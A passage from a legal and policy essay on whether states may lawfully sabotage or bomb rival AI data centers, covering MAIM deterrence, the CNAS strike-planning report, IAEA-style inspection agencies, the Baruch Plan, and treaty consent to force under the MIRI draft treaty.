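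The chapter uses treaties mostly as analogies. Besides the ABM Treaty, it cites the Open Skies Treaty, under which states allowed unarmed surveillance flights over their territory. Neither treaty let one party attack another. The ABM Treaty left both superpowers exposed to missiles, but neither had consented to being hit, and a promise not to bury data centers would not be consent to a strike either. Hendrycks and colleagues count it as an advantage that MAIM can stabilize relations "without lengthy treaty negotiations". In an earlier chapter, they dismiss a voluntary moratorium, arguing that states will break treaties that lack "the threat of force". That may be true, but it does not explain what gives a state the right to make the threat.

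Much of the chapter is a prediction that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities" and that states will act to disable projects that threaten them. It calls MAIM "the default regime", meaning that MAIM would arise even if no government adopted it as a policy. This prediction could be correct even if the conduct it describes is unlawful.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a game. In the simplest version, a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, both countries sabotage each other, although both would see the most economic growth if they cooperated. The model supports Hendrycks and colleagues' view that states have an incentive to sabotage each other, but Katzke and Futerman reached a more hopeful result by assuming different payoffs.

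Physical attack seems less likely. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* considers three scenarios involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at a wide variety of tasks, and judges war unlikely in absolute terms. It judges a preventive attack relatively more likely from a state trying to keep a monopoly on AGI than from one trying to stop a rival from getting a monopoly. A state protecting its monopoly would be attacking weaker rivals to stay ahead, so it could hardly claim to be defending a balance of power.

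In the chapter, Hendrycks and colleagues also urge states to expand their arsenal of cyberattacks on AI projects. This advice assumes that such attacks would sometimes be acceptable. They did not argue for that assumption in March 2025, but Hendrycks did six months later, in reply to critics.

### The claim of self-defense

One criticism of MAIM came from RAND, an American research organization that does much of its work for the US government. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) described threats to sabotage a rival's development of superintelligence as "unilateral and coercive".

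The phrase is not in itself a legal accusation, since trade sanctions are often unilateral and coercive, and states may lawfully impose many of them. It comes closer to one when a state threatens force, because the UN Charter forbids such threats. A threat to bomb would therefore differ legally from a threat to spy or to withhold chips.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that this criticism "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They argued that a state with sole access to superintelligence could probably dominate its rivals completely, and might even cancel out their nuclear deterrents. In their view, the state seeking such power is therefore the one acting unilaterally and coercively, and its bid "can be considered an act of war". A rival that threatens sabotage is trying to preserve some balance of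 power, and its threat "can be a proportionate and justifiable response".

This goes beyond the March 2025 prediction, because Hendrycks and Khoja are now saying what states would be justified in doing. They defend sabotage itself as well as the threat of it. They write that "disruption would clearly be warranted" if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were designing the next generation without human help.

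They do not cite Article 51 or any other rule of law. "Act of war" is an older diplomatic term that the UN Charter does not use, and a state could call many hostile policies acts of war without having suffered the armed attack that Article 51 requires. Whether building superintelligence could count as an armed attack, or as a sign that one is imminent, depends on how broadly the law of self-defense is interpreted.

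Hendrycks and Khoja concede that building superintelligence is "not yet widely viewed as a grave escalation". They expect this to change as national security officials grasp the danger, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. They write that once norms have shifted, states will have little difficulty justifying sabotage "diplomatically and domestically".

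Hendrycks and Khoja may be right about attitudes, and a shift in attitudes could eventually affect customary law. But states would have to accept such attacks as lawful, not just understand why a frightened government carried one out. Even then, ordinary custom cannot override the peremptory core of the ban on force. The concession also means that a state acting now could not appeal to the norms that Hendrycks and Khoja expect.

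Hendrycks and Khoja's account of how MAIM differs from MAD creates another difficulty for the self-defense claim. Wildeford and Delaney had objected that MAIM lacks the reliable threat of retaliation after an attack on which MAD depends. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that MAIM does not need retaliation, because states disrupt a project when they perceive it as an imminent threat, "not in response to an attack". They call this "preemption", but like the MIRI draft's "pre-emptive actions", it would mostly be preventive force. The word "perceive" also leaves the judgment of imminence to the state that wants to act.

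Three months after the American airstrikes of June 2025, they compared MAIM to "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts" to explain how MAIM is supposed to work. They do not argue that the bombing was lawful.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that sabotage can deter even if nobody can trace it to a particular state. That may be true, but a state that claims self-defense must report its actions to the Security Council, which it cannot do while keeping its role secret.

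Treaties play a larger role in their essay than in the original paper. They write that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty, but that more stable forms would include verification and enforcement. They see deterrence as a route to agreement, because wary rivals would accept a halt to development only if they could detect and stop violations. Until such an agreement exists, the only justification for MAIM is self-defense. An agreement might supply consent, but only from the states that joined it.

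### How great the danger is, and whether force is necessary

The argument weakens if the first state to build superintelligence would gain less than Hendrycks and Khoja assume. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted this assumption in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, noting that American and Chinese AI were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country that started an intelligence recursion could turn a small lead into an enormous one. If they are wrong, a rival's success would be the kind of setback that states have often suffered without gaining a right to use force.

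Self-defense must also be necessary, so it matters whether a state has alternatives to force. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also recommends resilience. A state that could make itself secure despite a rival's lead would struggle to show that bombing was necessary. Resilience would not remove the danger if superintelligence could overwhelm any defense, as Hendrycks and Khoja fear, or if its owner lost control of it.

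### Unclear limits and hidden projects

Several critics complained that MAIM has no clear redlines, meaning thresholds that would trigger sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja name the intelligence recursion as one. They also argue that deterrence does not need precise thresholds. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, and no rival seems willing to test how destructive the attack would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja add that laws often use vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence behavior.

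The comparison with domestic law is incomplete because MAIM has no equivalent of a court to settle disagreements over what is reasonable. The state that set the limit also decides whether a rival has crossed it, and then carries out the penalty. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that if all other communication fails, the first acts of sabotage may have to serve as the signal that the rival has gone too far. A host state in that position would have had no chance to comply. The MIRI draft at least sets numerical limits that a government can check before it builds anything.

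A clear limit would not be enough if rivals could not see what was happening inside a data center. Jason Ross Arnold discusses this problem in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* and stresses that MAIM relies on preventive sabotage, not retaliation. Poor visibility and sudden jumps in capability could catch states off guard. Rehman and colleagues similarly warned of premature attacks based on bad intelligence. A country might then destroy a data center that was training an ordinary model, in the sincere but mistaken belief that it was defending itself.

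David Abecassis of MIRI, who worked on its draft treaty, has argued that an intelligence recursion could finish in days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years. If Abecassis is right, a state would have to act before the recursion began, when it had less evidence of what the rival was doing and a weaker case that any danger was imminent.

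Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race for superintelligence in general and see inspections as part of the answer. This is a reasonable defense of MAIM as a strategy, but it does not help a government that has bombed an uninspected site and must show that the strike was necessary.

### Planning for strikes on China

The same idea reached a more conventional part of the American policy world in August 2026, in *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In it, Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, examined how AGI might affect competition between the United States and China. He asked what policymakers would face if AGI were imminent or already existed, and did not forecast when it would arrive.

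The published summary and recommendations do not mention bombing. They advise the US government to run an exercise testing "when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI", and to prepare to "reverse engineer or steal" the technology if China gets it first. They also advise setting up diplomatic channels on AI with allies and with China.

Press accounts attribute more explicit language to the full report. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes as writing that "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". Wilkins also quotes a passage saying that a "laggard state" whose rival reached AGI first could sabotage the leader's systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. According to other coverage, the report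 proposes that the government consider whether diplomatic, espionage, cyber and military measures would be feasible. The military options include preventive strikes before China develops AGI, and planners would have to weigh the risk of a general war.

At an online event the following week, Stokes said that agencies including the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. He compared this to how an earlier generation of policymakers had to learn about nuclear weapons and reason from the science to the policy. One press account combined this spoken comparison with what it presented as a written statement that bombing would cross "a major threshold" in relations with China.

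Headlines simplified the proposal further. WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* ("crazy proposal", 2026), a German report, presented it as a call for the United States to bomb China's AGI data centers. Stokes had asked officials to study and prepare for such strikes in case China was about to reach AGI first or had already done so, which is a serious step but not a recommendation to attack.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, an American watchdog group, called the idea reckless because it could start a war between two nuclear powers. He also objected that the strikes would be based on how China might use the data centers in the future, which is much the same objection that lawyers make to preventive force. In *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), whose headline calls the proposal extremely reckless, the Chinese news site Guancha accused the think tank of turning a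 technology that does not yet exist into a reason for attacking Chinese civilian infrastructure. WinFuture reports that Chinese state media likened such an attack to terrorism. The complaint about civilian infrastructure falls under the law of armed conflict and would arise even if the United States had a right to use force.

Stokes does not appear to have claimed such a right. His reported comment about justification at the event concerned intelligence, and the published summary gives no legal basis for a strike. In the one reported reference to law, he wrote that taking China's AGI technology would be justified "legally and normatively" because of China's own alleged theft of American intellectual property. That resembles claiming a right to take countermeasures against an earlier breach. Countermeasures cannot involve force, so the argument could not extend to bombing.

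The self-defense argument that Hendrycks and Khoja made would fit this case less well. They were concerned with superintelligence and dismissed "AGI" as too vague a threshold to guide a rival's behavior. CNAS itself expects that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". If so, China could reach AGI first without threatening America's survival. The two governments have also been setting up a channel for talks on AI since their leaders met in Beijing in May 2026, which would make it harder to argue that force was the only option left.

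The argument would also apply to both countries. When the report came out, the United States led China by some months in the most advanced AI models. If falling dangerously behind gave a state the right to attack, China would have the stronger claim, and its targets would be American data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues accepted the strategic version of this point in 2025, warning that if the United States started a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, China would not wait for it to succeed.

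## An international agency modelled on the IAEA

Under MAIM, each state decides whether a rival's data center is too dangerous. Several people and organizations would rather leave that judgment to an international agency, usually one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear power and sends inspectors to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons for AI from five international security agreements, including the IAEA.

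Such an agency would answer one of the main objections to MAIM, that a state might bomb a harmless site because of bad intelligence. Neutral inspectors would provide better evidence than a rival's spies could. But evidence that a data center breaks the rules does not give anyone the right to destroy it, so the agency's powers also matter.

### What the proposals would let an agency do

In May 2023, two months after Yudkowsky's article in TIME, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably eventually need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed that any project above a certain level of capability or computing power should answer to an international authority. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether projects met safety standards, limit how widely systems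 were deployed, and set security requirements. It could also track computing power and energy use. Companies could adopt parts of this scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then put it into law.

They did not mention force or explain what would happen if a government refused to admit the inspectors. They also doubted that anyone could stop the creation of superintelligence. They thought that stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. They therefore proposed an agency to supervise the large projects that the MIRI draft would ban.

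The following month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters that he would favor an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, which he valued for its expertise and limited regulatory functions. He added that only member states could create one. In July 2023 he told the Security Council that the bodies for civil aviation and climate science could also serve as models. Neither body has a military role. At the AI Safety Summit in Britain that November, according to UNRIC's *Secretary-General*, he urged states to base AI governance on the UN Charter and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. An agency founded on the Charter would be bound by its ban on force.

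Guterres returned to the subject at a summit in Barbados on November 23, 2026, where he asked states to develop a framework with credible and independent oversight for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he said they could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that states needed common baselines for the most advanced systems and shared methods of verifying risks. In the remarks quoted in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he mentioned force only in connection with AI weapons, where he wanted humans to keep control over the decision to kill, and did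 not suggest using force against AI developers.

Others made similar appeals around the same time. More than 300 experts and 90 organizations signed a Global Call for an international agreement on red lines for AI by the end of 2026, according to Just Security. Fortune (2026) reported in July that employees of rival AI companies had asked Washington to support an international effort on technical and governance tools. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) argue that international legal efforts to regulate AI are urgently needed in light of technology executives' warnings about it. Harold Koh was the US State Department's legal adviser under President Obama.

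Governments have moved more slowly. President Trump had executives sign an agreement in September 2026 that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to the Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026) see an ambition to build an alternative institutional structure. A post on Völkerrechtsblog builds on the Chinese proposal and cites the IAEA as a precedent. It outlines a treaty-based organization that would harmonize safety standards, monitor compliance and help spread the technology, none of which involves force.

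In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) describes the monitoring in more detail, imagining an agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips. A joint secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and, if something looked wrong, request "managed access", meaning an inspection under conditions that protect secrets. The two governments would decide beforehand what counted as a significant breach and what consequences would follow. Daley does not specify the consequences, so the outline neither includes nor excludes force.

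MIRI is the exception. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about its treaty proposal, Aaron Scher combined an international monitoring body with possible enforcement measures, including sanctions and the destruction of infrastructure. But MIRI's draft gives the right to strike to the parties, while its agency monitors and certifies.

### What the IAEA does about a violation

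Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, the treaty that created the agency, sets out what happens when inspectors find that a state has broken its obligations:

1. The inspectors report the noncompliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states.
2. If the Board agrees that there has been noncompliance, it calls on the state to remedy it "forthwith".
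3. The Board reports the matter to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly.
4. If the state does not fully correct the problem within a reasonable time, the Board may reduce or suspend the assistance that the state gets from the agency or from other members. It may also ask for the return of materials and equipment.
5. The General Conference, in which every member has a vote, may suspend the membership rights of a persistent violator. This needs a recommendation from the Board and a two-thirds majority.

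The procedure ends there, and nothing in the Statute lets the agency use force or authorize a state to use it. The agency may employ guards, but presumably to protect nuclear material in its own custody, which the Statute requires it to secure against sabotage and "forcible seizure". The Statute also requires the agency to respect the sovereign rights of states and to notify the Security Council of questions within the Council's competence. An agency modelled on the IAEA could therefore refer cases to the Council, whose power to act on them comes from the UN Charter.

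The Board decides most questions, including whether to refer a state, by a simple majority, and no member has a veto. A blogger writing as cknoll (2026) gives this kind of independence as a reason to copy the IAEA, since an AI verification agency's existence and authority would not depend on a Security Council veto. That is true of inspections and findings, but a veto could still block efforts to force a state to comply.

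The penalties that the IAEA can impose on its own would also work poorly for AI. Suspending assistance hurts only a state that receives some. An AI agency could make states depend on it by providing computing power, and participants at the Barbados summit proposed shared regional pools of chips for poorer countries. However, a government that could afford a cluster large enough to threaten its rivals would not need such a pool. Suspending its membership would make it even less likely to cooperate with the inspectors.

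### Where inspectors get the right to enter

Joining the IAEA does not by itself open a country's nuclear plants to inspection. Inspectors' rights under Article XII of the Statute apply only to the agency's own projects and to arrangements in which the parties have asked it to apply safeguards, the IAEA's term for its system of inspections and accounting. Where they apply, these rights are broad and include access "at all times to all places and data" that inspectors need.

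The agency's right to enter a state comes from its safeguards agreement with that state. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires members without nuclear weapons to conclude one covering all their nuclear material. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, so the agency inspects only the sites they have agreed to open. A note in MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that separate treaties established the IAEA, the NPT and the limits on American and Soviet arsenals.

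An AI agency would likewise need a second treaty obliging states to admit its inspectors. The nuclear precedent is the NPT, which exempts the five recognized nuclear powers, including the United States and China, from comprehensive inspections. If an AI treaty made the same exemption for the leading developers, it would leave out the data centers that most worry people who fear superintelligence.

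States also bargain hard over inspections. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that needed intrusive checks.

### North Korea

Vajiram & Ravi's *IAEA’s Non-Compliance Resolution*, a summary from an Indian exam-coaching site, lists six uses of Article XII.C before 2025, against Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Not all were confrontations. Romania had itself reported what its overthrown communist government had done, and Libya had just renounced its weapons program. The Board reported Syria in 2011, four years after Israel bombed the suspected reactor, and the Security Council took no action.

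North Korea is the clearest example of a state that defied the process. It joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in 1992. Inspectors soon found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared, and in February 1993 the agency asked to examine two waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in April. In May the Council called on it to reconsider its withdrawal and honor its safeguards agreement, but imposed no penalty.

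North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the NPT in June 1993, one day before it would have taken effect. A year later the IAEA's Board cut off most technical assistance, and North Korea responded by leaving the agency. The IAEA maintained that the safeguards agreement still bound North Korea, because the agreement depended on membership in the NPT, not the IAEA. A deal with the United States later in 1994 froze the plutonium program for eight years, so diplomacy outside the agency achieved more than the referral had.

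After that deal collapsed in 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors and, on January 10, 2003, announced again that it was leaving the NPT. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed that one day was enough because it had already served the rest in 1993. The NPT's members have never formally settled whether this withdrawal was valid. If it was, the inspectors also lost their legal right to enter, because the safeguards agreement lasted only as long as North Korea belonged to the NPT.

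The Board reported North Korea to the Council again in February 2003, and the Council did nothing of substance for more than three years. In October 2006, after North Korea tested a nuclear bomb, the Council imposed sanctions and demanded that the country return to the NPT and to safeguards, but it did not authorize force. North Korea has since built a nuclear arsenal.

An agency that copied only the IAEA's Statute would leave a loophole. A government could accept inspections while it bought chips and trained engineers, then give notice of withdrawal when it was ready to begin a forbidden training run. The MIRI draft's withdrawal rules, which would make a departing state dismantle its large clusters first, look like an attempt to close this loophole.

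### Iran

Iran has stayed in the NPT, and its case has gone through more of the procedure. The Board found it in noncompliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council the following February. The Council first told Iran to stop enriching uranium, then imposed several rounds of sanctions, beginning in December 2006, but it never authorized force. Its decisions were binding, had real economic effects, and helped produce the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear program. States suspended the Council's sanctions under that agreement and reimposed them in 2025.

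In the second referral, the Board found on June 12, 2025, that Iran had failed to cooperate over nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. The Israeli and American airstrikes of that month began the next day, but the finding did not authorize either country to attack. Iran's continuing noncompliance also did not settle whether the strikes that began in February 2026 were legal. Just Security's *Over 100 International Law Experts Warn* (2026) calls those strikes a clear violation of the UN Charter.

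The Statute requires the Board to report noncompliance to the Security Council, but it sets no deadline, and the Board put off the report in 2025. As Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026) explains, sending the case to the Council took another resolution. The Board passed it on September 9, 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China, which voted against it, have vetoes in the Council, so Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers action there unlikely.

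Almost 15 months passed between the Board's finding and its report to the Council. In the earlier case, the first sanctions also came about 15 months after the finding. Uranium enrichment is slow enough that a process of that length can still make a difference, but an AI agency working at the same pace might not report a noncompliant data center until long after the model was finished.

The bombing also damaged the inspection system. Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency in late June 2025. According to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), Iran cited the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, along with safety concerns. The IAEA Board stressed in a June 2026 resolution, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement unilaterally. Iran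 has since let inspectors into some undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power reactor, but not the bombed ones.

The strikes cannot explain the 2025 finding of noncompliance, which came before them and concerned uranium traces that the agency had spent years investigating. Iranian officials blame the noncompliance on the strikes, an explanation that fits the later dispute over access better. Before the attacks, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further, but it no longer knows how much of that remains.

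The same thing could happen after a strike on a data center. A host state that had admitted AI inspectors might expel them, and other governments would then know less about its remaining clusters than before. Chips and copied models are also easier to hide than enriched uranium.

To reduce delay, some arms control specialists have suggested that the Security Council adopt a general resolution before any particular dispute arises. If the IAEA later found a state in noncompliance and asked for help, the Council would be expected to order that state to grant inspectors wider access. This would give inspectors more power, but the order would still only require access, and any permanent member could veto the general resolution.

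### The Baruch Plan

The United States once proposed a nuclear agency with much stronger enforcement than the IAEA has. On June 14, 1946, US representative Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage all atomic activity that could threaten world security, including uranium mining, and would license and inspect all other atomic activity. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had.

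Baruch had taken the idea of an international authority from a report by Dean Acheson, then the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, a public official who had run a large government power company. Their report relied on early warning, so that if a state seized one of the authority's plants, other states would know and have time to respond before it could build a bomb.

Baruch added punishment that was to be "immediate, swift, and sure". He wanted states to treat certain acts as serious crimes, including possessing a bomb, seizing a plant and operating a dangerous project without a license. He did not specify the penalties, but sanctions and war were the obvious possibilities. He also wanted "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The five permanent members would have given up their veto on this one subject, so the Security Council could have acted against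 any of them.

American officials also looked for a way to bypass the Council. In July 1946 the US delegation suggested in a memorandum that the new treaty define "armed attack" to include certain steps taken before anyone used an atomic bomb. A grave enough violation might then trigger the right of self-defense. The MIRI draft's appeal to Article 51 closely resembles this idea.

The Soviet Union rejected the plan. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and he insisted on keeping the veto. Most UN members then sided with the United States, so without a veto the Soviet Union could expect to lose votes on whether to punish it. The plan would also have opened Soviet territory to foreign inspectors and halted Soviet weapons work while the United States still had its bombs. The United States would have had considerable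 say over when the system was complete enough for it to disarm. Stalin was meanwhile building a bomb and may not have accepted any version of the plan.

In December 1946 the commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to approve a report based on the plan. The plan then stalled in the Security Council, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

Acheson thought the provisions on punishment were dangerous and useless, since they would ensure a Soviet refusal and add nothing to what other states could do. He argued that punishing a great power would mean war under any voting rules. That objection would apply equally to an AI agency that tried to punish the United States or China. It is less persuasive when the host state is weaker and has a veto-holding ally, because abolishing the veto could then make lawful enforcement that would otherwise be blocked,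 without starting a war between great powers.

The IAEA grew out of a more modest American proposal, made by President Eisenhower in 1953, for an agency that would share nuclear material for peaceful use. The Soviet Union eventually joined it. The Statute of 1956 kept inspection but dropped Baruch's proposals for authority over the whole industry, guaranteed punishment of violators, and no veto over that punishment. These omissions made the agency acceptable to both superpowers, but they also mean that an AI agency built on the same Statute could not order a strike.

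## Whether a treaty can make a strike lawful

The IAEA's Statute does not permit anyone to use force, but states could write a different treaty. The MIRI draft is an attempt at one, and it relies partly on consent that states give in advance through the treaty. How much that consent permits depends on the host state's position at the time of the strike.

Suppose that the MIRI draft is in force and that the United States wants to bomb hidden chip clusters in Brazil, Indonesia, and India. Brazil is a party to the treaty. Indonesia joined but has since withdrawn, or its government objects as the aircraft approach. India never joined. Suppose also that the United States has neither Security Council authorization for the raids nor a valid claim of self-defense, since either would make consent unnecessary.

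### A host state that is still bound

The general rule on consent is that an act does not wrong a state that validly consented to it, as long as the act stays within the limits of the consent. This rule is Article 20 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments often cite them as a statement of customary law. The Commission's commentary adds that a state may consent in advance or while the act is under way. Approval given afterwards only waives the injured state's right to complain.

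The state must have actually expressed its consent, so the United States could not argue that Brazil would have agreed if asked. Error, fraud, corruption or coercion can invalidate consent. A ratified and published treaty would meet most of these requirements more easily than a minister's hurried phone call.

The limits of the consent could be a bigger problem. In the Commission's example, a state that lets another country's commercial aircraft cross its airspace has not consented to troop transports. But breaking a condition does not always put an act outside the consent. A visiting army that fails to pay its agreed rent breaks a promise but does not become an occupying army. Under the MIRI draft, a disproportionate strike would presumably exceed Brazil's consent, while a late public statement about the strike might only break a promise.

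These limits could also change after Brazil joined. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the treaty's technical agency can change the limits on training runs and chip clusters immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. Such a change lasts 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, extends it. The Council can also amend the treaty without the other parties' agreement. A lawful Brazilian cluster could therefore become a possible target within a day. Brazil accepted this procedure when it joined, which may be enough consent where only a technical number changes. Clear consent would be much harder to find for an amendment that widened the grounds for bombing.

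The closest existing model is Article 4(h) of the Constitutive Act of the African Union (AU), adopted in 2000. It gives the AU a right to intervene in a member state in response to war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity, if the Assembly of heads of state and government decides to. Opinio Juris' *Why Art. 4(h) of the AU's Constitutive Act Does Not Support UHI* (2018) argues that every member consented to such force by ratifying the Act, even if it dislikes a particular intervention. Unilateral humanitarian intervention (the "UHI" in the title) lacks that consent.

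A 1999 protocol of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) contains a similar clause. It lets ECOWAS act when someone overthrows an elected government in a member state, and a council of members can authorize intervention by a two-thirds majority. In July 2023 soldiers in Niger, a member state, overthrew the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum. ECOWAS gave them a week to reinstate him and threatened to intervene. *Intervention by invitation and the scope of state consent* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2023) argues that Niger had consented to intervention through the protocol and that its consent lasted until it left the organization.

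Buchan and Tsagourias point out that a treaty binds the state, not just the government that signed it, so a new government inherits the consent. They also argue that requiring consent again at the time of the intervention would make such clauses useless, because a government that had seized power or was committing atrocities would be unlikely to invite foreign troops to stop it. The same would be true of a government secretly trying to build superintelligence. The Security Council's power to use force also comes from a treaty, the UN Charter, and they see no difference in principle between that treaty and others that give an organization similar powers.

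The African clauses give the MIRI draft only partial support. Both clauses leave the decision to intervene to a body in which many states vote. Buchan and Tsagourias rely partly on this, since they regard the ECOWAS treaty as a kind of constitution that transfers powers from states to an organization. Under the MIRI draft, one party can decide to strike another without any vote. The African clauses also apply to events such as genocide or a coup, whereas the MIRI draft could permit force over a single training run.

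### The objection that no treaty can permit force

This objection rests on Article 53 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which voids treaties that conflict with a peremptory norm. If a strike on Brazil fell within the peremptory core of the ban on force, Brazil's advance consent would have no legal effect, just as a state cannot waive its people's protection from torture. The International Law Commission states that no state can release another from a peremptory norm, "whether by treaty or otherwise". But it adds that consent can matter in applying some of these norms, such as when a host state accepts a foreign military presence for a lawful purpose.

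Under Article 44 of the Vienna Convention, states cannot remove a clause that conflicts with a peremptory norm and keep the rest of the treaty. If the MIRI draft's article on Protective Actions were void for this reason, the provisions for chip tracking, inspections and limits on training runs would be void too. The Commission thought it would be excessive to void a whole treaty that was lawful on its face because of one unforeseen application, but this reasoning would not help a treaty with an entire article on military action. Scher and colleagues expect that in practice separate agreements would cover different parts of their draft. If negotiators put Protective Actions in its own treaty, the other provisions would remain valid even if that treaty were void.

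Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a member's Charter obligations prevail over conflicting obligations under any other agreement, but the other agreement otherwise stays in force. If bombing Brazil would breach Article 2(4) of the Charter, the United States could not justify the raid by citing the MIRI draft, even if the raid was too small to breach the peremptory core of the ban on force.

Scholars disagree about whether either article would apply to a party like Brazil. Buchan and Tsagourias deny that the ban on force is peremptory, contrary to most of the evidence Graham collected. Their other argument is stronger. If force used with consent lies outside Article 2(4), as Graham also believes, then a treaty that provides for it conflicts with neither the Charter nor a peremptory norm. They also know of no state or commentator who has called the ECOWAS treaty or the AU's Constitutive Act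 void on this ground.

Olivier Corten and Erika de Wet, whom Buchan and Tsagourias quote, take the opposite view of consent given years earlier. Corten argues that an operation is force against the host state unless the state consents to that particular operation. De Wet reaches the same result from custom. She accepts that practice since the Cold War is limited, but argues that African states and organizations have treated Article 4(h) and the ECOWAS protocol as leaving members free to withdraw their consent at any time.

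Scholars also dispute whether the AU needs the Security Council's permission, since the UN Charter forbids regional bodies to take enforcement action without it. Gabriel Amvane, writing in the African Human Rights Law Journal, holds that in principle the AU needs it, with some exceptions. Buchan and Tsagourias reply that intervention with the members' treaty consent requires no authorization. Even the best precedent for the MIRI draft is therefore contested on two grounds.

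Lawyers generally accept that a government may ask foreign forces to strike a target on its soil the next day. The strongest form of the argument from peremptory norms, that no state can ever consent to force, would make that request void too. The disagreement is about timing, in particular whether consent in an old treaty still counts on the day of the strike.

Both camps could accept a strike that stayed within the agreed limits if Brazil's government confirmed its consent on the day of the strike. It might do so if a criminal group had built the cluster and Brazil lacked the means to shut it down. But the treaty would then add little, because Brazil could have invited the United States to strike without one.

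A surprise raid is a harder case. The MIRI draft lets the attacker wait until the action begins to explain itself, or longer if security requires, so Brazil might not learn of the strike in time to confirm its consent or object. The treaty would be enough to make the raid lawful in Buchan and Tsagourias's view, but not in Corten's or de Wet's. Many strikes on parties would probably be surprise raids, because a government hiding a cluster would be the least likely to be warned.

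### A host state that objects

Now suppose that Indonesia, still a party, detects the American aircraft and announces that they may not enter. The Institut de Droit International's *Present Problems of the Use of Force in International Law* (2011), a resolution by a private association of eminent international lawyers, would let Indonesia do this. It requires a new request for each case of military assistance, even where a treaty provides for it. It also lets the host withdraw its consent at any time, whatever it promised in a treaty.

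The resolution is not binding, and it covers only help that a government receives against rioters, terrorists and the like, in situations short of civil war. One could argue that its rules should apply with more force to a strike on the government's own project, since a state that can send away troops who came to help it should also be able to refuse an attack. But clauses like Article 4(h) are meant for cases where the government does not want help, so a rule designed for friendly assistance may not suit them.

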